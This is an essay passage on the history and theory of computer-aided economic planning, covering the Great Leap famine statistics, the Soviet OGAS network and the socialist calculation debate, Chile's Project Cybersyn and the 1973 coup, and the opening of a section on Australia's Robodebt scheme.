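Some of the delay was technical. Most villages had no telephone, messages could take weeks to reach remote farms, and the central government needed over a year to establish the size of a harvest. If it had had accurate figures in November 1959, a clerk with an abacus could have recalculated the quotas, and a computer could have done it for every county overnight. To that extent, better machines might have prevented many of the deaths that Meng and colleagues attribute to the inflexible rule.

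But the figures were false, and adding them up faster by computer would not have corrected them. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own and depended on bureaus that local party leaders controlled. According to Fan and colleagues, its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real numbers in case the central government asked for them later. Accurate records therefore existed in at least some offices, but officials were too afraid to send them to Beijing.

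A better argument for computers is that they can use evidence that officials find hard to fake. Meng and colleagues, for example, estimated harvests with a formula based mostly on weather, soil, land and population. It explains 93% of the variation in output in ordinary years, and its estimates for the Leap years are within about two million tons of the corrected national figures for the provinces they studied. A planner with a similar formula in 1958 would have had good grounds to reject Tan's worst case of 375 million tons. Planners could not have had this exact formula, which relies partly on data collected after the famine, but even a rough version would have shown that harvests had not doubled in a year.

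Somebody would then have had to take the result to Mao, and the people best placed to do it had seen what happened to Peng. Mao also had simpler ways to check, such as having trusted people open the granaries, but he didn't use them in time. A series of visits by people who could speak with less fear finally persuaded the leadership. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi spent two months in his home district in Hunan and learned how far officials had inflated the harvests and how many people were starving. The party then reversed most of the Leap.

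## The Soviet computer network for planning the economy, 1962–1970

In the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov tried to persuade the Soviet government to run its planned economy through a national computer network. The government never built the network, which became known as OGAS, from the Russian for All-State Automated System. Its history shows who resisted the project and why, but not whether computers would have planned the Soviet economy well. By the 1960s economists had argued for forty years over whether anyone could calculate a good plan for a whole economy, and computers have revived that argument several times since.

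### Balancing supplies by hand

Gosplan, the state planning committee in Moscow, drew up the yearly plan with a method called material balances. For each important product, clerks listed where it would come from (production, imports and stocks) and who would use it (factories, builders, households, exporters and the state reserve). If uses of steel exceeded supply, they had to find more steel or cut somebody's allocation. But making more steel takes more coal, and digging that coal takes more steel for machinery and rails, so each correction upset other balances.

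The economist Wassily Leontief, who had left Soviet Russia as a young man, expressed these connections in an equation in the 1930s:

x = Ax + d

Here d is final demand, the goods that go to households and other end users, and x is the total output of each good. A is a table of how much of each good industry uses to make one unit of each product, so Ax is the amount of each good that industry itself uses.

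Take an invented economy that makes only steel and coal. A unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of coal, while a unit of coal uses up 0.3 of steel and 0.1 of coal. End users want 60 units of steel and 30 of coal. Then A = [0.2, 0.3; 0.4, 0.1], d = (60, 30), and the equation becomes:

steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × coal + 60

coal = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × coal + 30

The solution is 105 units of steel and 80 of coal. A clerk can also reach it step by step, starting with the amounts end users want, adding the inputs needed to make them, then the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on.

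| Round | Steel | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand only | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 68.1 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 102.1 | 77.0 |
| Exact solution | 105 | 80 |

Each round roughly halves the remaining gap, and planners who stop after two rounds leave the economy about 12 units short of each good. Gosplan balanced some 2,000 products, and a full table for them has 4 million entries, so its staff could not do many rounds by hand. When planned supply still fell short of demand, the planners often told factories to use less material per unit or cut supplies to low-priority users such as makers of consumer goods.

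The data also needed extensive cleaning before anyone could use them in calculations. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on Soviet planning, quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling. In 1962 Glushkov estimated that if planning stayed on paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

### What Glushkov proposed

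In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran the Defence Ministry's computer centre, suggested that the army and the civilian economy share a national computer network. In the same report he criticised the ministry for neglecting computers. The party expelled him and the ministry dismissed him over the report, according to *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), a history that includes the recollections of Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. Glushkov knew what had happened to Kitov. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to start work on a computer system for managing the economy.

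Glushkov's design had three levels. A computer centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 centres in other large cities, and these would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals at factories and other important sites. Data would travel over existing telephone lines in real time, and any terminal could contact any other. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would eventually replace cash.

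Officials would still have had to approve the plan, so OGAS was formally a decision-support system. But no minister could have checked the quantities of thousands of products one by one, and most of those figures would probably have taken effect because nobody objected.

Some accounts put the network's cost at 100 billion roubles or more, and others at 20 billion over fifteen years, with savings of 100 billion. In both versions, the savings are five times the cost, so the larger cost figure may be the savings mistaken for the cost. Spread over fifteen years, 20 billion roubles is under 0.5% a year of the Soviet Union's 1970 national income of about 290 billion, and 100 billion is a little over 2%.

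The American government took Soviet ambitions in this field seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He thought self-teaching computers might be managing whole complexes of Soviet industry by 1970 (Gerovitch, 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*).

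### Why the Politburo did not pay for it

Glushkov's plan went to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in 1970 with promises of support from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and from Kosygin, who was now premier, according to the New East Digital Archive. Neither man attended the meeting on 1 October. The Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project, according to the Danny Reviews review of Benjamin Peters's 2016 history, *How Not to Network a Nation*. But it withheld the money for a national network, and in 1971 the party congress endorsed only the expansion of local information systems. Glushkov had warned the Politburo that economic difficulties later in the decade would force it to return to the question anyway.

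In *The Soviet Internet* (2016), a summary of his research, Peters blames rivalry between institutions for the network's failure. He rejects technical backwardness as the explanation because the Soviet military already had working computer networks. OGAS came under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. By Glushkov's account, Garbuzov told the Politburo about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights and music on and off and the hens laid more eggs, and he suggested starting with that.

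Opponents could reasonably object to the network's cost. Some economists wanted to give factories more freedom and judge them by profit, and Glushkov recalled them assuring Kosygin that their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree. Computers were also scarce. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a census in January 1970 counted 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States. Soviet factories built only about 350 of the country's best machine, the BESM-6, in twenty years. Glushkov might have struggled to equip his centres even with full funding.

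Cost does not seem to have been decisive. During the 1970s the government spent heavily on computers for management, but each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, as Gerovitch describes. Officials were apparently willing to pay for computers as long as they didn't have to share the data. Glushkov had already met this attitude in the defence industry. His colleagues had installed a control system at a television factory in Lvov within two years and developed a standard version for other plants. The government ordered 600 of these systems for nine defence ministries, but most of the ministries preferred to keep their own, as Malinovsky reports.

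The rivalry explanation is the best available, but much of the evidence for it comes from Glushkov, who was on the losing side. He gave his recollections in January 1982, when he was dying of brain cancer, and he had reason to blame ministers instead of the weaknesses of his own plan. He once calculated his "organizational efficiency coefficient" at 4%, because he had to speak to twenty-five officials before the government would consider a problem.

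### Why factories hid what they knew

Rivalry between ministers explains the Politburo's refusal of the network in 1970 better than factory managers' wish to hide information does, because the managers had no vote there. Their secrecy would have mattered more if the network had been built. Soviet managers in the 1960s were seldom in as much danger as the Chinese officials who sent false figures out of fear during the famine, but they still had good reasons to mislead the planners.

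Managers earned bonuses for meeting the plan, and planners usually based next year's target on this year's output. A factory that revealed spare capacity therefore got a harder target. Supplies were also unreliable, so managers asked for more than they needed and hoarded the surplus. Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), found that they habitually kept safety margins of this kind.

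Suppose that the coal mine managers in the earlier example report needing 0.4 units of steel per unit of coal when they need only 0.3. The plan rises from 105 units of steel and 80 of coal to about 117.9 and 85.7. Every equation still balances, so the computer reports no error. The country makes 12% more steel and 7% more coal, but end users still receive 60 units of steel and 30 of coal. If each unit of either good takes an hour of direct work, people work 10% longer. The mines receive about 8.6 units of steel that they don't need, and the rest of the extra output is used to make that steel.

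If the steelworks can't produce more than 105 units, the mines' exaggeration directly reduces the steel left for households and other end users. The mines still dig 80 units of coal, but they take 32 units of steel instead of 24, so end users get 52 instead of 60. The plan then shows a steel shortage, which gives every other factory a reason to exaggerate its needs too.

Planners can reward managers for reporting honestly what their factories can make, at least for a while. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a bonus scheme that Soviet planners had recently introduced. A manager promises an output and earns a bonus for each unit promised, a smaller bonus for each unit above the promise and a larger penalty for each unit below it. Suppose these are 2, 1 and 3 roubles, and the factory can make 100 units. The manager earns most by promising exactly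 100, which brings 200 roubles. A promise of 80 earns 160 plus 20 for the extra output, and a promise of 120 earns 240 minus a penalty of 60, so either brings only 180.

But the manager also thinks about next year. If planners see that he can make 100 and raise his starting target, he gets one good bonus and then has to work harder every year afterwards. Planners could promise never to use what they learn, but then they would lose much of the value of learning it.

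According to Gerovitch, ministries computerised this system without changing the incentives. Lower officials kept sending flattering figures, and people exchanged accurate information locally, like goods on the black market. The number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The later figure deserves some doubt, since it amounts to about eight documents a day for every Soviet citizen.

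### Can a planner calculate without a market?

Even with honest managers, Gosplan would have faced a problem that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised in 1920. Suppose a ministry can build a bridge with 300 tons of steel and 20,000 hours of work, or with 200 tons and 30,000 hours. The first design is cheaper only if 100 tons of steel are worth less than 10,000 hours of work. In a market, steelmakers and builders buy and sell, and the resulting prices make it possible to compare the two designs. If the state owns all the steelworks and mines, nobody trades in steel or machinery, and Mises argued that the planner then can't make the comparison.

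The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. The board announces prices and tells state-owned firms to keep their costs as low as they can at those prices. If steel runs short, the board raises the price, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it. Lange's board needs to see only shortages and surpluses, much less than a full table of every factory's needs.

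Hayek objected that such a board would still react too late. Lange's managers would also have little reason to follow his rules faithfully, since they would neither keep the profits nor bear the losses.

Lange returned to the subject in "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, after his death. He now thought he could answer his critics more simply, by putting the equations into a computer and getting the solution in under a second. He described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. His answer assumes that somebody can give the computer the right equations, and Hayek's objection was that no single office has them.

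Mathematicians had meanwhile found a way to calculate prices without a market. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich in Leningrad invented linear programming, a method for finding the plan that produces the most of a chosen mix of goods from limited resources. The method also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the plan's result would improve with one more unit of that resource. If the shadow price of a ton of steel is higher than that of 100 hours' work, the ministry should build the bridge that uses less steel. Kantorovich had answered Mises in principle, provided the planner knows the resources, the techniques and the goal.

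In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed planning in physical quantities and measuring costs in hours of labour. Their method adds the direct work on a product to the work that went into its inputs. In the steel and coal example, if each unit takes an hour of direct work, a unit of steel takes 2 hours 10 minutes in total and a unit of coal 1 hour 50 minutes. The 60 units of steel and 30 of coal that leave industry then contain 185 hours of labour, which equals the hours worked to make all 105 units of steel and 80 of coal.

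Mises had already objected that labour time leaves out the scarcity of natural resources and treats an hour of skilled work like any other. Labour accounting also depends on honest reports. The mines' false figure raises the calculated labour time for coal to about 2 hours 9 minutes.

### Balancing a plan and finding the best one

Estimates of how long a computer would need to plan an economy range from minutes to a thousand years, largely because people have different calculations in mind.

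Balancing a plan means working out how much industry must produce to meet a given final demand, with one recipe for each product. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that most products use few direct inputs, so nearly all the entries in A are zero and the computer can skip them. With 12 million products, 100 inputs each, and 50 rounds of the procedure in the steel and coal table, the computer would do 60 billion multiplications, which would take six seconds at ten billion a second. Treating the same product in each of 1,000 towns as a separate good would increase the time to about 100 minutes.

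Finding the best possible plan is much harder. The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined this calculation in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For the fastest known methods of linear programming, he gives the number of arithmetic steps as proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If n and m both grow a thousandfold, the work grows about 30 billion times. Shalizi takes from the economist Alec Nove the figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983, and generously assumes that a computer could find the best plan for that many in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to cover places as well. With 1,000 places the calculation takes about a thousand years.

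Accepting a less accurate plan saves little computing time, because that time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. As far as anyone knows, calculating the best prices and letting firms respond to them is no easier than calculating the plan itself. Real production is even harder to plan because it involves fixed costs. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no general method solves large problems of this kind efficiently.

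Shalizi's thousand-year estimate is a worst-case bound, and a real economy's structure may make it much easier to plan. Newer methods that exploit the zero coefficients in the planning equations have made far larger problems practical since he wrote. No market finds the best possible plan either, so a planner only has to do better than real markets.

Shalizi considers splitting the calculation among many processors, each of which computes its own part of the plan largely independently of the others. This makes the calculation manageable, but each processor then closely resembles a firm, public or private. A planner who splits the work this way has partly returned to decentralised decisions for purely computational reasons.

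### Whose goals the plan serves

Someone has to define "best" before a computer can find the best plan. Kantorovich's method requires a weight for every product, and these weights determine how many bedsheets are worth giving up for one more lab coat. Kantorovich often avoided setting weights by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, but as Shalizi notes, planners then have to choose the proportions.

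No electorate could vote on 12 million weights, and majority voting can fail to rank even three projects. Suppose a third of citizens rank hospitals first, housing second and railways third. Another third rank housing first, railways second and hospitals third, and the remaining third rank railways first, hospitals second and housing third. Two thirds then prefer hospitals to housing, two thirds prefer housing to railways, and two thirds prefer railways to hospitals. Whichever project the planner puts first, a majority would rather have another one, so even a faster computer couldn't find a plan that most people prefer to every alternative.

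Markets also set weights like these, but without a vote. They respond to demand backed by money, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's need. Shalizi, quoted in MetaFilter's *Linear Programming Will Save Us From the Invisible Hand* (2012), calls this as much a choice of values as a planner's weights. Elected governments can partly correct a market's weights through taxes, benefits and public services, and citizens can argue about each of these separately.

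### A simulated contest between planners and markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares a computer planner with two simulated markets in invented economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, with an input–output table like Leontief's. The results seem at first to favor the planner decisively.

The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3%, solves the input–output equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the simpler market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The second market, which Fernández Salguero calls a meta-market, adds smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, pollution, corruption and violations of rights. It combines the scores using 25 different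 sets of weights, since people disagree about what matters.

| | Planner | Meta-market | Simpler market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training economies | 0.1018 | 0.2679 | 0.3072 |
| Average loss in five test economies | 0.1100 | 0.2697 | 0.3127 |
| Unmet essential need after a fuel shock | 7.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. It also won in 100 further economies. A search for conditions where it would lose found none.

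Fernández Salguero argues that these results do not show that planning is better, because the program gives the planner an advantage. It assigns the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, and in a representative economy 61 sectors (40.7%) have no firm. No firm can enter an empty sector, however high the price rises, while the planner sets a supply target for every sector. Running more economies can't remove this advantage, because it is present in every one.

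The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, so even a brutal plan would score perfectly on that measure. Only the planner uses the input–output table. It also tries to meet at least 94% of essential demand, one of the things the scoring rewards, while the markets have no similar rule. Fernández Salguero adds that the test economies mostly come from the same families as the training ones, and that the search for weaknesses took only eighteen steps in each of five cases.

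In another part of the study, participants exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%. Audits caught 91.5% of the lies, and lying left participants worse off on average. But nobody can bribe or deceive the program's auditors, and the program gives them an independent estimate close to each participant's true need. Soviet planners had no such estimate for most factories.

The simulation solved a sparse input–output system with 2,600 sectors, roughly the number of products Gosplan balanced by hand, in about a hundredth of a second. This supports the narrower conclusion that the arithmetic, which overwhelmed Soviet clerks, is no longer a serious obstacle. People who reject computer planning today need a different argument.

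### What machine learning might change

Planners can now use machine learning to check what dishonest managers report, a tool Lange and Glushkov didn't have. A model can estimate a factory's output from its electricity use, lorry traffic and satellite pictures, and use people's purchases to forecast what they want. Large retailers and manufacturers already use such forecasts to plan internally on a huge scale, although they also learn from market prices outside the firm.

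Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig extend this argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They suggest that AI can turn workers' local know-how into data that a distant owner can use, and help that owner process much more of it. If they are right, some knowledge that Hayek thought only local people could use will move to the centre, and control may move there too.

This would weaken Hayek's argument but not refute it. People change their behaviour once they know what the model measures. If planners judge a factory's needs by its electricity use, a manager can leave the machines running overnight, much as earlier managers asked for more steel than they needed. Records of what people buy also reveal little about goods that shops never stock or that some families can't afford.

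New products are harder still to plan for, because no records exist for something nobody has made. According to Malinovsky, the Soviet seven-year plan for Ukrainian industry, which began around the time Glushkov was designing control computers, made no provision for manufacturing computers. Glushkov's institute built them anyway at a radio factory in Kiev. It later developed the Mir, a small computer with a screen and a light pen, but eventually stopped improving it. Andrei Ershov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, said that if the institute had continued, the country would have had the best personal computers in the world. A learning system might have predicted demand for the existing Mir quite well, but it would have had much more trouble predicting that millions of people would one day want a computer at home.

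A market can also overlook a good idea, but an inventor turned down by one investor can try another, while under a single plan one refusal may be final. Gerovitch reports that by the 1980s a Soviet factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

Better predictions would also have intensified the struggle over OGAS by making the network more valuable to control. Whoever ran it would have known what every ministry produced, held and spent. With electronic payments instead of cash, the same office could have followed a household's purchases and perhaps blocked them. Soviet citizens could not dismiss the leaders who would have controlled that office, and if those leaders preferred weapons to housing, a faster computer would have helped them build more weapons.

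## Project Cybersyn: computer-aided planning under an elected government in Chile, 1971–1973

In November 1971, a year after the Politburo declined to pay for OGAS, Chile's elected socialist government began work on a computer system to help it manage state industry. Project Cybersyn (from "cybernetics" and "synergy") was far smaller than OGAS, but its engineers built part of it. The project lasted less than two years, until a military coup ended it and put a stop to elections in Chile.

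Salvador Allende narrowly won the presidency in 1970 and wanted to make Chile socialist while keeping its elections, free press and constitution. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other firms, and it had trouble running them. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how the governing parties divided the managers' jobs equally among themselves. Some of the managers they appointed were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to obey a manager from another party.

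Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer had applied cybernetics to the steel industry, and he thought a well-run organisation should work like the human nervous system, which pulls a hand back from a hot stove before the person has thought about it. In the same way, Beer wanted factories to deal with their own problems and senior managers to hear only about those the factories couldn't solve.

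### What the engineers built

The first part of Cybersyn was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. The team found 400 of them that the previous government had left uninstalled in storage. Beer's early reports described a tool for controlling the economy in real time, but each firm could send its figures only once a day. According to Medina, the telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly.

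The second part was Cyberstride, a set of programs that checked factory data for unusual figures. It ran on one mainframe because the state computing agency had only four and could spare just one. Engineers visited each factory, charted how materials moved through it, and chose about five figures to watch, such as output or energy use. They also planned to track the share of workers absent each day as a measure of "social unease". The programs ignored figures within the normal range and estimated whether an abnormal figure was a passing accident, a lasting change or the start of a trend.

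Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972. By May 1973 the government counted more than 100 enterprises, 26.7% of those it had nationalised, as part of the system to some degree. This count probably overstates how much the programs did, since other research suggests that engineers had modelled and connected only about twenty factories by the end of the project.

The third part, an economic simulator called CHECO, was meant to let officials try out a policy on a model before applying it to the country, but it never got beyond experiments. The team tested it against national statistics and got poor results, which they blamed on out-of-date data.

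The last part was an operations room in Santiago, with seven chairs facing one another and screens on the walls. It had large buttons instead of keyboards so that people who couldn't type could call up charts. The team completed a prototype in late December 1972, and Allende visited it, but no one managed the economy from it. The best-known images of Cybersyn are pictures of this room, which make the project look much more finished than it was.

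### How a factory got time to solve its own problem

Beer's design gave each level of management a deadline. An alert was supposed to travel as follows:

1. The factory sends its figures to Santiago, and Cyberstride compares each one with its normal range.
2. If a figure is outside the range, an alert goes to the factory's manager and to nobody else.
3. The manager has a fixed time to solve the problem in whatever way he chooses. Engineers set the length of this period for each firm.
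4. If the figure returns to normal in time, nobody above the manager hears about it.
5. If it doesn't, the alert goes to the committee responsible for that industry.
6. If the committee also fails, CORFO's general managers take over. They can call in more senior officials to move resources between industries.

Suppose a cotton mill normally produces between 9,000 and 11,000 metres of cloth a day, and its manager has four days to deal with an alert. The table shows two invented problems that look identical on the first day.

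| Day | Output with a broken machine (metres) | Output with a cotton shortage (metres) | Who knows about the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 7,000 | The manager |
| 2 | 7,000 | 6,000 | The manager |
| 3 | 9,500 | 5,000 | The manager |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,000 | The manager and the textile committee |
| 8 | 10,000 | 9,500 | The manager and the textile committee |

The manager repairs the machine with a part from a nearby mill. Officials in Santiago would not have known that the mill had the part, and they never learn that the machine broke. The manager can't solve the cotton shortage, because every mill nearby is short as well. On the fifth day the textile committee hears about the shortage, finds a mill in another province with cotton to spare, and has some sent.

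The length of the deadline matters a lot. Suppose ten such alerts occur in a month. Managers can solve eight in two days, but the other two need the committee, which takes three days once it learns of them.

| Manager's deadline | Alerts that reach the committee | Total days of low output |
|---|---|---|
| None; the committee hears at once | 10 | 22 |
| 2 days | 2 | 26 |
| 4 days | 2 | 30 |

The mills lose the fewest days if the committee hears about problems immediately, provided it can cope with five times as many alerts. With a hundred mills, it would get 1,000 alerts a month, including 800 for problems that managers would have solved themselves, and it might take much longer than three days to deal with the other 200. A two-day deadline is better than a four-day one because the committee gets the same two alerts from each mill sooner. Beer called choosing these deadlines "designing freedom".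 He believed the right ones would give factories as much independence as the stability of the whole system allowed.

This design combines local correction with central backup. The person closest to the problem gets the first chance to solve it, but he can't hide a failure for long because the alert moves up without his permission. Chinese officials could hide a famine from Beijing in 1959 partly because no such rule existed, but Beer's rule would not have been enough to stop them, since it depends on factories sending true figures. It also detects only what the engineers chose to measure. A mill that produces plenty of bad cloth sets off no alert, and Cyberstride gave the mill's workers and customers no way to raise one.

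The team didn't follow the rule consistently. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the factories' figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO, the central agency, without notifying the managers. Beer had planned for the managers to get the information first.

The alerts could also be too slow to help. *Beer's ideas*, a critical essay on his theories, repeats a story about a cement factory manager who learned that he might run out of coal, travelled to the mine and settled the matter in person. Several days later, Cybersyn warned him of a possible shortage. Managers had little reason to send figures for such late warnings, and the team had to keep reminding them. At MADEMSA, an electrical appliance maker, work on Cybersyn stopped when the manager who supported it left.

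### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 a truck owners' association with about 40,000 members went on strike to stop the government from creating a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long, and without trucks its towns would soon have run short of food and fuel.

Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, and the government extended the telex network beyond industry. *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from Medina's 2011 book, cites Beer's estimate of 2,000 messages a day and his description of the noise of 20 machines typing at once in one room. The messages told officials which roads were open, where the government's trucks were, and which places most needed fuel or raw materials. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, said the network helped the government coordinate about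 200 loyal trucks while about 40,000 drivers were on strike.

The government survived the strike, and Medina concludes that the network helped. The evidence is mostly the recollections of people who ran the network or worked for the government, and nobody can say how much worse the shortages would have been without the network. Allende also brought three senior military officers into his cabinet to end the strike, which may well have mattered more. Any help the network gave came from letting officials exchange news quickly, with little contribution from the alert software or the simulator.

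Afterwards CORFO used the telexes to write a daily report for the president on production, transport and shortages. The figures were several days old, whereas the government had previously waited about six months for economic statistics. The newer figures would have removed most of the delay in noticing a problem if officials had been ready to act on them.

Getting figures faster could not stop prices from rising, however. By the official index, consumer prices rose about 22% in 1971, 163% in 1972 and more than 500% in 1973. The government was spending much more than it collected and printing money to cover the difference, while its price controls encouraged people to sell goods on the black market. A factory manager could do nothing about this. In the example above, if the mill produced its usual 10,000 metres of cloth every day, Cyberstride would report no problem, even if traders hoarded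 the cloth and shops had none to sell.

Chile also suffered from a fall in the price of copper and from American efforts to cut off its foreign credit. Flores, whom Allende had made a minister after the strike, came to think that the country's problems were too large for Cybersyn. When truck owners began another strike in August 1973, the telex network again helped officials find trucks and open roads, but it couldn't protect drivers. Opponents attacked trucks, buses and trains, and by the middle of the month 20 people had died.

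### Would Cybersyn have freed workers or controlled them?

Beer meant Cybersyn to give power to workers. When he first explained his model to Allende, the president asked for a system that would decentralise decisions, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. Beer had reserved the top position in the model for the president, but when Beer reached that part of the explanation, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer later argued that workers should draw the charts of their own factories, since nobody knew a plant better than someone who had spent his life in it. He wanted workers' committees to use the operations room, and the team planned simpler rooms inside the factories, equipped with blackboards.

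Beer also proposed Project Cyberfolk, which would have put meters in a sample of homes so that people could show the government whether they liked a politician's speech while they watched it on television. He hoped that ministers would respond to public discontent instead of repressing it. He said little about how the signals would travel, and the project never got far enough to settle whether they would identify the household. If they had, the government could have used them to learn who its opponents were.

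The press in Chile and abroad criticised Cybersyn. In January 1973 the magazine *Ercilla* ran an article about Mr Beer's "big brother", and in February the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised. The American computer expert Herb Grosch didn't believe that Beer's team could have built such a model in a few months on such primitive equipment, and thought Chile was lucky that they hadn't. Grosch was closer to the truth than *Qué Pasa*, because Cybersyn tracked only a few production figures in a minority of state firms and could not control a population.

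The critics had reason to worry about what Cybersyn might become. Early in 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems. By his account, members of Chile's opposition also admired the design, apart from workers' participation. Beer warned in April 1973 that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if a government took them without the rest of his plan. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, later replied that Cybersyn could work only in a society organised around autonomy, so a coercive version would have been a different project. But a design based on autonomy protects workers only while the people running the system want to keep it.

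Medina found that the engineers had instructions to design the factory models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. One engineer called the process "fairly technocratic" and "top down" and said that it did not include talking to the man at the spinning machine, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018). Most workers never heard of Cybersyn, and the coup came before the team's training courses could have much effect.

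Managers were hardly more interested in Beer's ideas. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by them. Managers accepted Cybersyn as a way to do their usual job better, and Kohn feared that it would increase bureaucracy. One exception was MADEMSA, where, according to its former manager, employees used the production figures to calculate bonuses and encourage collective effort.

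Medina finds signs of the old hierarchy even in the operations room. Beer said that the large buttons would remove "the girl", meaning the typist, between the men in the chairs and the machine. The designers evidently expected men to make the decisions and thought of workers as factory workers, not secretaries. Cybersyn seems to have left relations between workers and managers much as they were.

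### The coup

During the project, Chile still passed the removal test. In the March 1973 congressional elections, Allende's opponents won a majority of the votes, but not the two thirds of the Senate they needed to remove him. On 8 September, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces bombed the palace and seized power, and Allende died inside. Members of the team fled CORFO's headquarters carrying project documents. Officers tried several times to understand the system, failed, and had the operations room dismantled. Flores spent three years as a political prisoner.

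The junta under General Augusto Pinochet closed Congress and banned or suspended the political parties. Chileans did not elect another president until December 1989, a year after Pinochet lost a referendum on staying in power.

In 1991 an official truth commission recognised 2,279 people as killed or disappeared for political reasons, most of them by the state. Later official bodies raised the total to about 3,200, including roughly 1,100 people who disappeared after their arrest. A separate commission recognised 28,459 survivors of political imprisonment and torture in 2004 and 2005, and its successor added 9,795 in 2011, for a total of 38,254.

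The dictatorship arrested and tortured people without Cybersyn or central planning. Soldiers and secret police were enough, and daily figures on cloth production would have been of little use to them. The regime sold most of the state's companies and freed most prices. Hayek had warned in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that economic planning leads towards dictatorship, but in 1981 he told a Chilean newspaper that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism. Chile had computer-aided planning under a president whom the constitution allowed people to remove, and then markets under a ruler they could not remove, which supports treating the danger of central planning separately from the danger of unremovable rulers.

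Critics of planning can plausibly argue that Allende's economic policies contributed to the coup, because shortages and inflation turned many Chileans against his government and gave the officers an excuse. But the United States was also working to damage the economy, and many countries have gone through severe inflation without a coup. The argument is also about nationalisation, price controls and government spending, which all began before Cybersyn produced any output.

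Cybersyn is weak evidence for or against computer planning. The software ran for only eighteen months, in a minority of state firms, during an economic crisis. Nobody has published a comparison of factories that used it with factories that didn't, and there is no good record of how often an alert led a manager to solve a problem. We also can't know whether a finished system would have given workers the influence that Beer intended or helped ministers give more orders.

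In the late 1980s Uruguay's elected president, Julio María Sanguinetti, followed his country's economy with a system built on Cybersyn's short-term forecasting method. Beer advised the Uruguayan team at first, but he lost interest as the project became an information service for senior officials.

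## Robodebt: automated welfare debts under an elected government in Australia

Cybersyn sent alerts to managers and officials, who decided how to respond. The Australian government gave software much more power in the scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, it used an automatic calculation to claim that it had overpaid welfare recipients, and each debt took effect unless the person disproved it. This was central algorithmic control under a government that voters could dismiss. The method had no legal basis, but it continued for about four and a half years, during which the government won a general election.

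### How a year's pay became a debt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. Employers report these people's pay to the tax office, often as one annual total. The Department of Human Services had compared the two records for years. Each year its staff picked the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employers for details.

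Robodebt replaced most of this work with a letter in which the department told recipients to go online and explain why the two records differed. If they didn't answer, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the tax office's figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission into the scheme, describes this procedure in the overview of her report, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

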